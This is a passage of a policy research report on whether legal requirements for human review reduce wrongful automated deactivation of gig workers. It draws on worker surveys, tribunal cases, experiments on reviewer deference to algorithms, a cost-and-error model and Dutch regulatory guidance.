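The ordinance could also supply the missing totals. The City of Seattle's *Reporting Guide for Network Companies* requires companies to submit data every quarter, including the length of deactivations. Colorado's SB24-075, in force for ride-hailing companies since February 2025, also requires appeals procedures and regular reports on deactivations. Neither law appears to have produced published reversal rates yet. New York City has passed a deactivation law for ride-hailing drivers, but its Department of Consumer and Worker Protection was still proposing the detailed rules in July 2026 (DCWP, 2026).

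### Whether outside appeals reduced automated deactivation

Nobody appears to have shown that deactivations fell after any of these laws took effect. Seattle offered a good opportunity to test this, because from July 2021 to the end of 2022 drivers in the city could appeal to an outside body, while drivers elsewhere in Washington could not. If Uber had deactivated a smaller share of drivers in Seattle than in nearby Tacoma in that period, and the two shares had been similar before, the ordinance would be the most likely cause. The university's study covers the right period but only the cases that reached Seattle's centre. It also does not establish whether software or a person made each decision, and Uber told Yoon-Hendricks that humans control its process.

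Australia provides some direct evidence against the claim that institutions slow high-stakes AI. Uber Eats extended its automated performance management by introducing an 85 per cent threshold in late 2024, a few months after a law against unfair deactivation took effect. The company may have expected the tribunal to accept the system, as the tribunal did at first.

The Ayyub ruling could still end part of the practice, because Uber Eats can no longer safely limit its reviewers to five matters. The ruling requires real human judgment before the final decision but leaves most of the earlier automation in place, so the software may go on calculating ratings, warning couriers and issuing preliminary notices.

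Back pay may give platforms a better reason than fines do to review cases carefully. Suppose one deactivated driver in ten appeals, 80 per cent of them win, and each winner recovers $2,500. The platform then pays an average of $200 per deactivation. A twenty-minute review costs about $12 at the wage assumed earlier for the Dutch fine, so it saves money if it prevents more than 6 per cent of those payments. A ten-second check would prevent almost none of them, because an outside panel is more concerned with whether the decision was right than with whether an employee approved it. If only one driver in a hundred appeals, the average payment falls to $20, and the same review must prevent more than 60 per cent of the payments to save money. The incentive therefore depends on how many drivers know about the appeal, qualify for it and can afford to wait.

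## Surveys and reports from workers

Tribunals and arbitration panels hear only from workers who appeal. Surveys can also reach workers who gave up, never learned why they lost access, or did not know they could object. Existing surveys suggest that deactivation is common, but they offer almost no evidence on whether requiring human review makes it less common.

### Forty deactivated workers in Texas

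Human Rights Watch surveyed 127 platform workers in Texas between December 2022 and March 2023. Its partner, a drivers' association called Rideshare Drivers United, hired one local worker each in Austin, Dallas and Houston to recruit others through social media and flyers in places such as restaurants and supermarkets. Any adult who had worked for a ride-hailing, food or grocery app in Texas for at least a month could take part in return for a $15 gift card. Although 476 people answered at least one question, Human Rights Watch kept 127 responses after removing ineligible, duplicate and fraudulent entries and extreme earnings figures.

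Forty of the 127 workers, or 31 per cent, said that a platform had deactivated them at least once. Elsewhere Human Rights Watch gives the share as "over a third", perhaps because some people skipped the question. Nearly half of the 40 said the platform eventually cleared them of wrongdoing, which Human Rights Watch takes as a sign of a high error rate. That is a fair reading for these workers, but it rests on fewer than 20 people. The sample was not random, and Human Rights Watch warns against generalising from it. Even in a random sample of 40, a result near 50 per cent would have a margin of error of about 15 points either way.

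One of its interviews describes such an error. In November 2020 the grocery-delivery company Shipt told Sandra C., a worker in Austin, that more than 10 per cent of her deliveries were late and that she had to take an online course. Her screenshots showed one late delivery in over 60. She took the course anyway because it seemed easier than appealing. Shipt then deactivated her for not completing it, and she had to retake it twice before she got her account back.

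The survey is much weaker evidence that software made these decisions. Human Rights Watch calls deactivation "a largely automated process", but its survey results on deactivation cover whether workers lost access, what explanation they received and whether they understood how to appeal. A worker could answer those questions without knowing who or what had made the decision. Simet and Bacciarelli (2026), in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*, nevertheless write that nearly a third of the Texas workers had been deactivated "by an algorithm", which goes further than those results. Amazon told Human Rights Watch in May 2025 that it does not use automated technology to terminate Flex drivers and that "there is always a human involved". The human's role isn't clear from that statement, so the review could still be token.

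### A larger survey in California

Rideshare Drivers United's *Fired by An App* (2023) reports a survey that the association ran with the Asian Law Caucus, a civil rights group. Between April and July 2022, 810 current and former Uber and Lyft drivers in California answered online in English, Spanish, Chinese or Arabic. Two thirds said that Uber, Lyft or both had deactivated them, temporarily or permanently.

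The organisers sent Rideshare Drivers United's *Rideshare Job Security Survey* to the association's members and their networks and advertised it on Facebook. The title named the subject, so drivers who had lost an account had more reason to open the survey than drivers who had never had trouble, as the organisers acknowledge. The true share among all California drivers is therefore probably lower than two thirds, but nobody can tell by how much.

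Deactivated drivers' answers about what happened next depend less on who chose to respond, though drivers with a grievance may still be overrepresented. Thirty per cent said the company gave them no reason. Among those who could point to an explanation, 42 per cent said the company had cited a customer complaint and 10 per cent a low rating. Uber, by contrast, said on its website that background-check issues were the most common reason drivers could not use their accounts and that its review process was "human-led", Bienasz reported in Entrepreneur. Both accounts could be right if drivers do not think of an expired document or a delayed background check as deactivation.

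The survey's figure for successful appeals, 10 per cent for each company, is a share of all deactivated drivers, not just those who appealed. Another 9 per cent of deactivated Uber drivers appealed and never got a response, and 9 per cent got one but felt that Uber had not seriously considered their case. If these groups include everyone who appealed, 28 per cent of deactivated Uber drivers appealed, and about 36 per cent of those who appealed won. By the same calculation, 22 per cent of deactivated Lyft drivers appealed, and 45 per cent of those won. Both success rates are well below the 80 per cent for represented drivers in Seattle, although Seattle's centre may also have had stronger cases.

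Drivers may have filed few appeals partly because they knew little about the process. Forty per cent of deactivated Uber drivers said the company had not told them enough about how to appeal. James Jordan, who had driven for Uber since 2016, appealed and offered his dashcam footage. He said that nobody took up the offer and that he learned the real reason for his deactivation, a set of old passenger complaints, only after going to a small claims court.

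### Why the two states cannot be compared

Proposition 22, which California voters passed in November 2020, was already in effect when these drivers answered. It requires companies to give deactivated drivers an appeals process. Wallace (2026), in *USA*, reports that Rideshare Drivers United sued Uber in April 2026 for allegedly ignoring that requirement. An appeals process need not involve a human reviewer, but this rule is the closest thing to a human review mandate in either survey.

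| | Texas | California |
|---|---|---|
| Fieldwork | December 2022 to March 2023 | April to July 2022 |
| Respondents | 127 | 810 |
| Work covered | Ride-hailing, food and grocery delivery | Ride-hailing for Uber and Lyft |
| What respondents reported | Deactivation at least once | Temporary or permanent deactivation at any point |
| Share reporting it | 31% | 66% |
| Appeals requirement | None that Human Rights Watch describes | Proposition 22 |

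In the table, the share of workers who had ever been deactivated is 66 per cent where the law requires an appeals process and 31 per cent where it does not. Differences in recruitment could explain much of that gap, and so could differences in how long people had worked. If a worker's chance of deactivation is *q* each year, the share who have ever been deactivated after *t* years is 1 − (1 − *q*)^*t*. Deactivated drivers in California had worked for Uber for 4.5 years on average. If that was typical of all respondents there, a share of 66 per cent corresponds to a yearly risk of about 21 per cent. At the same yearly risk, 31 per cent of workers would have been deactivated after about 1.6 years.

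Asking whether a worker has *ever* lost an account is also a poor measure of a new law's effect, because the answers include deactivations from before it took effect. A question about the past twelve months, repeated every year, would be far more useful. Other US surveys can't be used to calculate a deactivation rate, because they included only people who had already lost access. *Driven Out By AI*, by the Action Center on Race and the Economy, covers 727 such drivers across the country. Wishnia's *NYC App-Based Drivers* reports that more than two thirds of 341 deactivated drivers in another survey had received no notice.

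### Evidence from Europe

European surveys would be more relevant because the GDPR has restricted solely automated decisions since 2018. Human Rights Watch's *Gig Workers in France Need Protection as Regulations Take Shape* (2026) describes a survey of around 1,000 food couriers in Paris and Bordeaux, but the findings it highlights concern pay and hunger and include no deactivation rate to compare with the American ones. In the previous year, 56 per cent of the couriers had gone a whole day without a proper meal because they lacked money, which shows how hard it would be for many of them to wait two weeks for a platform to review a suspension.

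Human Rights Watch reported that a union in Britain had documented at least 35 Uber drivers who lost their accounts, apparently because of errors in the company's face check. The list shows that such cases occur under European-style data-protection law, but not how often, because the union knows only about the drivers who came to it. Published company figures don't show how often either. Uber's 2021 count of European removals covers only those for low ratings, which is too narrow to compare with the California survey.

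Countries have been slow to adopt the laws required by the Platform Work Directive, which gives researchers a chance to collect better evidence. Simet and Bacciarelli wrote on 1 December 2026 that only Italy, Slovakia and Estonia had done so. Researchers could survey workers for the same platform in two countries, one of which adopts its law well before the other, and repeat the survey a year after the first country's law takes effect. If deactivations fell only in that country, the law would be a plausible cause. Suppose 20 per cent of workers lose access each year and the law reduces this to 15 per cent. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that fall, the researchers would need around 1,900 randomly chosen workers, about fifteen times the Texas sample, in each country in each round.

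### What workers can see of a decision

Even a survey of that size would depend on what workers can observe. Kumar and Narayanan (2026), in *The Algorithmic-Human Manager*, interviewed 16 gig workers in and around Delhi and Bengaluru, along with 21 executives, business leaders and worker advocates. (Krishnan Narayanan, a researcher at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, is not the Narayanan who co-wrote *AI as Normal Technology*.) Asked who decided on orders, pay and incentives, workers named supervisors, store managers and even "a team in Bangalore". Many believed that the app only carried out people's decisions, although Kumar and Narayanan attribute much of this management to algorithms.

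American campaigners tend to assume that software made the decision, while these Indian workers assumed that a person did. The Indian workers may be partly right, because people write the rules that the software applies. But both groups are guessing from outside the company, so a worker's belief about who decided is poor evidence of whether a decision was solely automated. Researchers would learn more by asking workers whether anyone contacted them before the block. Workers know the answer, and the Amsterdam appeal judges treated it as important.

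Workers' accounts of the appeals process are more reliable. The Indian workers used chat support more than any other feature and found it helpful for urgent problems during a delivery, such as reaching a customer. For deactivations, penalties and missing pay, they complained of inadequate answers and a lack of explanations or deadlines. One said a former platform's chatbot "does not listen to or understand our issues". Some platforms let workers call support directly, but others made them submit a ticket and wait for a call. The workers wanted to be able to phone a person and get a decision within a fixed time. Another interviewee, an advocate or executive, said platforms sometimes close accounts permanently without explanation, in some cases after workers had protested about their conditions.

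For *Algorithms of Exploitation*, published in 2026, Human Rights Watch interviewed dozens of workers in the United States, Britain, Kenya, Lebanon, India, Mexico and several other countries. The interviews cannot show how common a problem is, but workers in very different places described similar ones. Graeme, a bicycle courier in Scotland, said of trying to raise a concern, "There's no office you can go to, no one you can speak to." Susan, a driver in Nairobi whom platforms had suspended several times, said she accepted trips that felt unsafe because refusing them would lower her rating. A count of deactivations would miss this effect, because the threat of losing an account can influence workers even if the platform never closes it.

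### A right that people must know about to use

Human review usually begins with a request, so it helps only people who know they can make one. In April 2025 the Dutch data-protection authority commissioned a survey of residents' knowledge of their rights, which it published a year later. PPC Land's *Most Dutch people do not know their rights when algorithms decide* (2026) reports that 37 per cent did not know they had a right to human intervention in automated decisions, while only 11 per cent were unaware of their right to find out what an organisation does with their data.

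The research firm Invior invited 10,000 members of a citizens' panel and received 1,480 complete responses, which it weighted by age and gender. This sample is better than those in Texas and California, although people who join such panels are probably more interested in public affairs than most. It covers residents in general, not platform workers. Couriers who recently moved to the Netherlands may well know less about Dutch rights than the average resident, but a platform's notices could make some workers better informed.

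The share of respondents who did not know of the right to human intervention is probably higher than 37 per cent. Respondents chose from a list of rights in which Invior had included an invented one, the "right not to be treated by a computer", and 37 per cent believed that it existed. If respondents who did not know of the right to human intervention were just as likely to guess that it was real, only about 41 per cent of all respondents actually knew of it. This estimate is rough because one right may sound more plausible than the other, but people in the follow-up discussion groups also had not realised they could invoke the right to human intervention.

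Nineteen per cent of the survey's respondents said an organisation had made a decision against them that it could not explain. Of these, 44 per cent complained to the organisation and 39 per cent complained to nobody. Among those who did not complain, 31 per cent did not know they could and 27 per cent did not know where or how.

If 1,000 wrongly deactivated workers behaved in the same way and reviewers corrected 80 per cent of the cases they received, the 440 workers who complained would win 352 corrections. If the 226 who stayed silent for lack of knowledge had also complained, they would have won about 181 more. Workers who have lost their income probably complain more often than people refused a loan or a job, so the actual number of missed corrections could be smaller. Still, a platform could reduce the number of reviews, and save money, by explaining the process badly.

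Under a human decision rule, the platform must involve a person whether or not the worker knows about the rule. But enforcement still depends partly on complaints, as in the Dutch case against Uber. In the Dutch survey, only 5 per cent of people who had an unexplained decision made against them contacted the authority.

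## Experiments and field evidence on human reviewers

Human review helps a wrongly flagged worker only if the reviewer notices the mistake and has the power to undo it. Reviewers' accuracy can be measured by the share of wrong flags they reject and the share of correct flags they reject by mistake. Both rates are needed, because a reviewer who clears every suspected fraudster rejects all the wrong flags but also all the correct ones. Few experiments on human oversight report both, and none appears to have tested platform staff deciding whether to deactivate workers.

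### Ben Green's critique and the replies

After algorithms caused injustices in public services, many legislators responded by allowing governments to use them as long as a human had some control over the final decision. They had not checked whether people could exercise that control. Ben Green argued in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021, published in a law journal in 2022) that if people can't, these policies backfire, because they reduce scrutiny of the algorithms without fixing the harm.

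The argument implies that a human review mandate might make automation easier for platforms, since a platform that employs reviewers can point to them when critics or courts object. Uber won its first Amsterdam case on deactivation in 2021 partly by describing a two-person check that nobody had tested.

Later writers have proposed raising the standard of review instead of abandoning it. Levitina (2024), in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act*, points out that the GDPR requires human intervention but sets no requirements for the reviewer's qualifications or training, which leaves room for "compliance washing". Levitina proposes that companies assess their reviewers as rigorously as their software, with detailed job descriptions and periodic performance checks. *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, an opinion piece in The Parliament Magazine, calls for testing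 whether oversight works.

Another reply to Green's pessimism is that some professionals do correct algorithms. The evidence from their jobs is more encouraging than most of the laboratory results.

### Reviewers in experiments

In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson, Sim and colleagues asked 528 people to choose among equally qualified white, Black, Hispanic and Asian male job candidates with help from a simulated AI model. The researchers controlled how racially biased the AI's recommendations were. According to the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025), participants picked white and non-white candidates at equal rates when they had no AI or a neutral one. With a biased AI, according to the summary in *BiasLab* (2026), they chose the candidates it favoured up to 90 per cent of the time.

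The candidates were equally qualified, so no single choice was clearly wrong, and the bias became visible only across many choices. A platform reviewer who checks one courier's photographs at a time is similarly unlikely to notice that the face check fails more often for some groups than others.

Professionals deferred much less in an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, but they didn't remove the bias either. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. Each participant chose whom to hire or lend to in 12 pairs of applicants, and their pay depended on how well a chosen applicant had performed. Some decided alone, while others saw recommendations from a "fair" AI that ignored gender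 and nationality, or from a "generic" one that used both and strongly favoured men. The researchers told participants that relying on the generic AI might lead them to discriminate.

Even when the AI clearly preferred one applicant, participants chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time, slightly above chance. They were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the generic, discriminatory one. Yet the generic AI still influenced them. Participants who decided alone slightly favoured women, those with the fair AI showed no gender bias, and those with the generic AI discriminated against women.

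Participants in the study seem to have chosen poorly when to override the AI, although it doesn't give separate rates for rejecting good and bad advice. Most would have earned more by always following the AI, and those who had its help earned no more than those who didn't. Evidence that a platform's reviewers often overrule its software therefore wouldn't show that they do so in the right cases.

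Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, studied face recognition, which is closer to what platforms do. They took pairs of photographs that four commercial algorithms had wrongly matched and mixed in some true matches. Each of 801 untrained volunteers judged 12 pairs. The volunteers caught some of the false matches, but fewer of those that had passed the algorithms' stricter security settings. The number they caught also depended on which algorithm had made the mistake.

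A stricter setting lets through only pairs the software rates as very similar, and these apparently tend to look alike to people too. If the same holds for other kinds of flag, human review will catch a smaller share of errors as software improves, because the remaining mistakes will be harder for people to spot.

The results do not transfer directly to a case like Manjang's, where the suspected error was the opposite one, software failing to recognise the right person. The volunteers also didn't see the algorithm's verdict, so they couldn't defer to it, whereas an employee who opens a file marked "mismatch" can. But the researchers chose very similar faces, and reviewers would probably do better on a typical set of errors.

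These experiments provide little evidence about time pressure. Edakoth and colleagues set no time limit, although most volunteers finished within ten minutes, or about 50 seconds per pair. Gaudeul and colleagues varied the type of AI, not the time available. There is more evidence on whether explanations help reviewers, and it is discouraging. Gaudeul and colleagues showed participants how each characteristic had affected the AI's grade, but the discriminatory AI still swayed them. In an experiment described in The Parliament Magazine, people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked.

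### Where professionals do correct algorithms

The largest recent field experiment found that human reviewers did not simply follow an algorithm's scores. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) studied admissions officers at a selective US university, who were shown a score from 1 to 10 for each applicant. The researchers built two similarly accurate models, which gave different scores to more than 70 per cent of applicants. For each of 19,545 applications, they randomly chose which model's score the officer would see. A more favourable score did not meaningfully raise an applicant's chance of admission.

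The officers read essays, recommendation letters and information about each applicant's background, and the university never used the score as a cut-off. The experiment shows that people with plenty of other information can avoid being swayed by an arbitrary number. It couldn't test whether they correct errors, because admissions decisions have no agreed right answer.

Child welfare offers better evidence on correction. Lee and colleagues summarise a study by De-Arteaga and others of hotline workers who decided which reports of possible abuse to investigate. The workers were less likely to follow the algorithm when the score on their screen was wrong, even though overriding it required a supervisor's approval. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, Cheng and others found that workers' judgment reduced the gap between Black and white children in the rate at which cases went forward, from 20 per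 cent to 9 per cent.

Discretion can also make decisions worse. A study by Albright, cited by Lee and colleagues, found that when Kentucky introduced default bail recommendations based on risk scores, judges were more likely to override them in favour of harsher conditions if the defendant was Black. Sele and Chugunova found that human monitors were less likely to step in when recommendations were least accurate. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges and algorithms, reports that judges in one trial followed the recommendations 70 per cent of the time, and that in another study a subset of judges outperformed the algorithm. Results therefore depend on who the reviewer is, and averages can hide these differences.

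### What is known about platform reviewers

Uber has made several public statements about its reviewers, all in general terms. *Driver access to the platform* (2023), a set of Uber slides for officials in Minnesota, says that support agents manually review all consumer reports and that humans are involved in the "vast majority" of decisions about account access. The phrase "vast majority" implies that some decisions involved no human. Uber's (2026) policy for Colorado promises that manual reviews "will always play a role". Uber's *Fairness in the driver seat* says that every appeal is evaluated by a real person, "never by automated systems alone".

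That last phrase could allow an AI system to summarise the driver's evidence, recommend an outcome or draft the reply, with an employee approving the result. It isn't clear whether Uber does any of this. Drivers can upload video, photographs and other documents with an appeal, which may give a reviewer information that the original flag lacked. This information would help if someone looked at it and was allowed to act on it.

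Uber and its competitors do not seem to have published how many reviewers they employ, how long each case takes, how many cases a reviewer must finish in a shift, or how often reviewers reject a flag. These figures would distinguish careful review from token review. Court and tribunal records add only a few details, such as that some of Uber's reviewers worked in Poland, the Philippines or India.

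Reviewers' instructions matter more than their location. In the case of Umair Ayyub, the Canberra courier, the five-matter limit would have stopped even a conscientious reviewer from acting on most of his explanation. The tribunal criticised Uber Eats with the words "illogical and arbitrary", according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Deactivated Uber drivers allege reliance on automated system leads to unfair decision-making*. Uber's spokesperson said that decisions about access are "never made lightly". Uber Eats was applying a general procedure, so other couriers who fell below the threshold probably faced the same limits, though one case can't establish how the company treats everyone.

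### The Dutch guidance on meaningful intervention

The Dutch data-protection authority has tried to specify what a reviewer needs. It consulted on a draft in March 2025 and published the final guidance on 23 July 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025). *Practical guidelines for algorithmic decision-making* (2025), on the government's Digital Government website, confirms that the guidance resulted from that consultation.

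The guidance is final but is not a new law. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Consultatie Betekenisvolle Menselijke Tussenkomst* (2025) records that some consultation respondents asked about the guidance's legal status. The authority's press release, *Better decision-making with AI* (2025), calls the document practical help and says that it leaves open what counts as a "decision" and when one affects someone substantially. A platform that ignores the advice does not automatically break the GDPR, but it may find it harder to persuade the authority that its reviewers do more than approve flags.

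*Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), draft guidance from the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, groups its questions under people, technology and design, process, and governance. In one example, a customer of a delivery service complains about a courier, and an algorithm uses the customer's rating to decide whether the complaint needs investigation. An employee separately considers whether the complaint is specific and serious, because a vague one might be an attempt to harass the courier. Uber Eats, by contrast, counted unexplained negative ratings against Ayyub.

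In the draft, the authority suggests having reviewers decide some cases before they see the algorithm's result, because a red risk score can make someone look guilty before the reviewer has read anything, and people tend to hold on to the information they get first. It also suggests mixing in people the algorithm did not flag, so that reviewers cannot assume everyone in the queue is a suspect. It says reviewers should be able to correct the data, ask for more, and contact the person concerned when something looks odd.

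The authority says that intervention is less meaningful when reviewers have less time, but it sets no minimum because the right amount depends on the decision. It warns against daily quotas and cites research on social media moderators, who often had only a few seconds to judge each flagged post and earned very little. Those moderators are a plausible comparison for platform reviewers, but nobody has shown that the two groups work at the same pace.

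Formal authority to overrule the software may not be enough either. Staff at Polish job centres could correct the profiles that an algorithm assigned to unemployed people, but their handbook said that the system recorded every change. A trainer also warned staff in the pilot that the ministry would check their corrections and that they would have to explain them. Staff rarely corrected a profile. This is the best evidence here on accountability, and it suggests that making reviewers answer only for their overrides encourages them to agree with the software. The Platform Work Directive partly addresses this problem by protecting oversight staff from dismissal and discipline, but a manager could still question them about each correction.

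An organisation must also be able to prove what its reviewers did. According to a summary by the Belastingdienst, the Dutch tax service, the authority was concerned that meaningful human intervention did not always follow when software selected someone, or that the service could not yet demonstrate that it did. Uber had a similar problem in Amsterdam. Evidence of careful review in one case doesn't show that other cases were reviewed carefully. *Meaningful human involvement*, by the ICO, the British data-protection regulator, describes a recruitment process in which a manager carefully considers the successful candidate but rejects another with a click because of a low automated score. A platform could likewise investigate the flags it finds doubtful and confirm the rest with a click.

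### Errors and hours in a simple model

The number of mistakes left after review depends on three quantities. If software produces N flags, a share w of them are wrong, and reviewers catch a share d of the wrong ones, then the number of wrongful deactivations that remain is

N × w × (1 − d)

If software flags 1,000 workers for deactivation and 20 per cent of the flags are wrong, it would deactivate 200 workers by mistake if nobody intervened. Reviewers who catch 10 per cent of the errors would leave 180, and reviewers who catch 80 per cent would leave 40. Checking all 1,000 flags would take 50 hours at 3 minutes a case, or 500 hours at 30 minutes. The catch rates are assumptions, since no platform has published one.

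| Time per case | Share of errors caught | Errors left | Reviewer hours | Hours per error caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 minutes | 10% | 180 | 50 | 2.5 |
| 3 minutes | 80% | 40 | 50 | 0.3 |
| 30 minutes | 10% | 180 | 500 | 25 |
| 30 minutes | 80% | 40 | 500 | 3.1 |

More time helps only if the reviewer can use it. A half-hour review could still belong in the third row, the worst use of money in the table, if the reviewer isn't allowed to consider the worker's explanation. The second row is possible when the decisive evidence is easy to see, such as when a courier has uploaded a photograph of the parcel at the right door.

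The first and last rows are probably the realistic alternatives for most cases. Careful review takes ten times as many hours as the quick check but catches eight times as many mistakes, so it costs only about 25% more per mistake caught (€94 compared with €75, at €30 an hour). The platform may still prefer the quick check, because the courier bears most of the loss from a mistake.

If better software gets only 2 per cent of flags wrong, reviewers who spend 30 minutes on each of 1,000 flags and catch 80 per cent of the errors will find 16 mistakes in 500 hours, at a cost of about €940 each. A rule that requires the same care for every flag slows automation by adding cost, but it is poorly targeted because the cost per corrected error rises as the software becomes more accurate, which is when a platform is most tempted to drop the reviewer.

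Reviewers also reject correct flags. If they do this for a share f of the correct ones, the total number of wrong outcomes is

N × [w × (1 − d) + (1 − w) × f]

In the example with 200 wrong flags and 800 correct ones, reviewers who catch 80 per cent of the errors but also clear 10 per cent of the real fraudsters leave 40 wrongful deactivations and 80 missed frauds, or 120 wrong outcomes compared with 200 without review. If they clear more than 20 per cent of the fraudsters, review produces more wrong outcomes than it prevents. For reviewers who catch only 10 per cent of the errors, that limit is 2.5 per cent. Counting both kinds of mistake equally is crude, because a wrongful deactivation may leave a worker unable to pay the rent, while a missed fraud may cost the platform only the price of a few meals.

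The formula holds only if someone reviews every flag before it takes effect, as a human decision rule requires. If review happened only on request and 44 per cent of wrongly deactivated workers complained, as in the Dutch survey, reviewers who catch 80 per cent of the errors they review would leave about 130 wrongful deactivations instead of 40.

The model also shows why a platform's override rate, which the Dutch authority suggests monitoring, is hard to interpret on its own. A platform where 20 per cent of flags are wrong and reviewers catch a tenth of those errors has the same 2 per cent override rate as one where 2.5 per cent are wrong and reviewers catch 80 per cent. For every 1,000 workers flagged, the first platform wrongly deactivates 180 and the second 5.

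The authority's draft includes a better test, which it calls mystery shopping, where an organisation plants false results among the real ones and counts how many its reviewers catch. If each platform planted 100 false flags, reviewers on the first would catch about 10 and those on the second about 80, a difference far too large to be chance. The draft warns that monitoring can make reviewers less willing to challenge the algorithm, so an organisation has to explain the purpose of these tests carefully.

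Without tests of this kind, researchers have to guess. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), which simulates how US authorities could check food-assistance payments, also assumes that a fifth of AI flags are false. When the assumed rate of successful human correction rises from 60 to 100 per cent, the number of jurisdictions that reach their error target by reviewing only AI-flagged cases rises from 17 to 21. Failed corrections still use up staff time in the simulation, as they do in the table above.

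### From the laboratory to platform staff

No experiment gives a catch rate that could be applied to Uber's reviewers. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) criticises oversight research for relying mostly on artificial checking tasks or general concepts and rarely studying what overseers do at work. A volunteer who judges 12 pairs of faces in one afternoon is in a very different position from an employee who has reviewed such pairs for a year.

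Some of the differences favour the employee, who knows the common types of fraud and can look up trip records, but an employee may also grow bored, have a quota to meet and rarely learn whether a blocked driver was innocent. Loyalty to the employer also matters. Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed 13 of their participants, who saw their role as representing the company's perspective and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. If a platform's guidelines favour removing doubtful accounts, its reviewers will probably remove them.

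The experiments are therefore good evidence that adding a person does not reliably correct an algorithm, but they are a poor guide to how many errors platform staff miss. The field studies are more useful for identifying what helps. The child-welfare workers and admissions officers could use information beyond the score, while Ayyub's reviewers received such information but had to ignore it. Having independent information and permission to use it is therefore the best-supported condition for meaningful review. The Polish case supports protecting reviewers who disagree with the software. More time would plausibly help too, but the argument for it rests mostly on common sense, because these studies did not measure how the share of errors reviewers catch changes with the minutes spent on each decision.

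Platforms could measure how many mistakes their reviewers miss at different speeds by planting the same false flags in a fast queue and a slow one. This test would fit easily into the evaluations held every two years under the Platform Work Directive, but the Directive does not require it, so a platform can complete an evaluation without finding out how many mistakes its reviewers miss.

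## Decisions that fall outside the legal definitions

Human review helps a worker only if the law counts what happened as a reviewable decision. A platform could leave a courier's account open but stop sending orders, or let a fleet company end the contract. The courier would lose the same income as in a suspension, but a count of suspensions would not include the case.

The table lists six ways a decision can fall outside the legal definitions. All six occur in practice, but no public evidence appears to prove that a platform adopted any of them to avoid a human review requirement.

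| Form | Evidence that it happens | Article 22 of the GDPR | The Directive's human decision rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal human sign-off | Court and tribunal findings | Applies if the person has no real influence | Requires a human, but sets no level of effort |
| Short or repeated suspensions | Workers' accounts; Dutch investigation | Applies if the effect is serious enough | Applies whatever the length |
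| Fewer or worse job offers | Italian cases; workers' accounts | Probably applies to a large loss | Probably applies to a large loss |
| Lockouts at quiet times | Press reports from New York City | Doubtful if only demand matters | Arguable |
| Locks after failed identity checks | Individual cases | Applies if the lock is automatic and lasts | Probably applies |
| Work through fleet companies | Common business model | May apply to the platform's own score | Depends on national rules for intermediaries |

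### Sign-offs and short suspensions

Umair Ayyub's case in Australia and the Amsterdam appeal provide the strongest evidence, which is for nominal sign-off, where a person approves a decision in name only. Neither case establishes why Uber set up its reviews that way.

Legal scholars disagree about how easily a company can avoid Article 22 by adding human reviewers. Gellert and colleagues considered Uber's review team clearly sufficient, while Levitina warned of "compliance washing". The 2023 appeal ruling supports Levitina's view, because the judges examined the same team's work and were not convinced that it was sufficient.

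Under the European Union's Platform Work Directive, a platform gains less by having a person sign off on the software's decisions, because the Directive also covers software that only supports a decision. Even when a person actually makes the decision, Article 9 requires the platform to disclose the main factors the software considers, their relative importance and the grounds for suspending an account.

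In Washington State, drivers can appeal only after three consecutive days without access, so they cannot appeal shorter suspensions. A platform could repeatedly block a driver for two days and restore the account for one, and the driver would lose 20 days in 30 without ever qualifying for an appeal. There is no sign that any platform does this, although the Nairobi driver quoted earlier described repeated suspensions of increasing length.

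The Directive sets no minimum length for a suspension, so a person must decide on even a one-hour one. Its right to a review is less useful for short suspensions, because a platform has two weeks to reply and can answer long after a three-day block has ended. The worker could then claim only compensation. Under Article 22, a platform can still argue that a brief block is too minor to be covered, unless the courts uphold the Dutch authority's decision on Uber.

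### Lockouts in New York City

In 2024, news organisations reported that Uber and Lyft were locking New York City drivers out of their apps when demand was low. The city's minimum pay rule gave the companies a reason to do so. It divides an amount for each trip's distance and time by the utilisation rate, which is the share of working time that drivers spend with passengers:

minimum pay = (miles × rate per mile + minutes × rate per minute) ÷ utilisation rate

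If the amount in brackets is $12, the company must pay $20 at 60 per cent utilisation and $24 at 50 per cent. Locking out drivers who would otherwise be waiting raises utilisation and keeps down the pay for each trip.

The lockouts show that platforms will change who can log in when a legal formula makes idle drivers expensive. Because the platforms were responding to a pay rule, the lockouts are not evidence that they avoid human review.

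It is unclear whether the Directive would require a human decision for a similar lockout in Paris. The broad definition of restriction in its recitals seems to include a lockout. A platform could reply that it was managing the number of drivers online and had made no decision about any individual. It could also have one manager close the app for a whole district and claim that a human had decided for all 5,000 drivers there. Article 22 applies less clearly, because it concerns automated processing of personal data, and a lockout based only on local demand uses hardly any personal data. But if the app exempted drivers with high ratings, it would be using personal data to decide who could work.

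### Failed identity checks

When face recognition rejects a courier, the platform can describe the locked account as an unfinished login. On this view, the platform has made no decision, and the courier still has to prove their identity, as they would after entering a wrong password.

The Directive's recitals give platforms good reasons to check identity. They describe couriers renting their accounts to undocumented migrants or minors, and call reliable verification "key". Some of the business leaders and worker advocates whom Kumar and Narayanan interviewed in India described selfie checks and location tracking as tools against fraud. Preventing fraud is a plausible reason to introduce these tools, whatever the law requires on human review.

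The human decision rule has no exception for identity checks. A worker can retype a password immediately, but someone like Pa Edrissa Manjang, whose face the software failed to match, may have no way back in without a person's help. A court could reasonably treat a request for a second photograph as part of logging in, but treat a lock that continues after it as a restriction. A platform that bought the check from another company would still have the same duties, because recital 55 applies them even when an outside provider runs the software.

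### Fleet companies between the platform and the driver

Some drivers have no contract with the platform and work for a fleet company that contracts with Uber or a competitor. If the platform tells the fleet company that a driver's fraud score is too high and the fleet company dismisses the driver, the platform can say that another company's manager made the decision.

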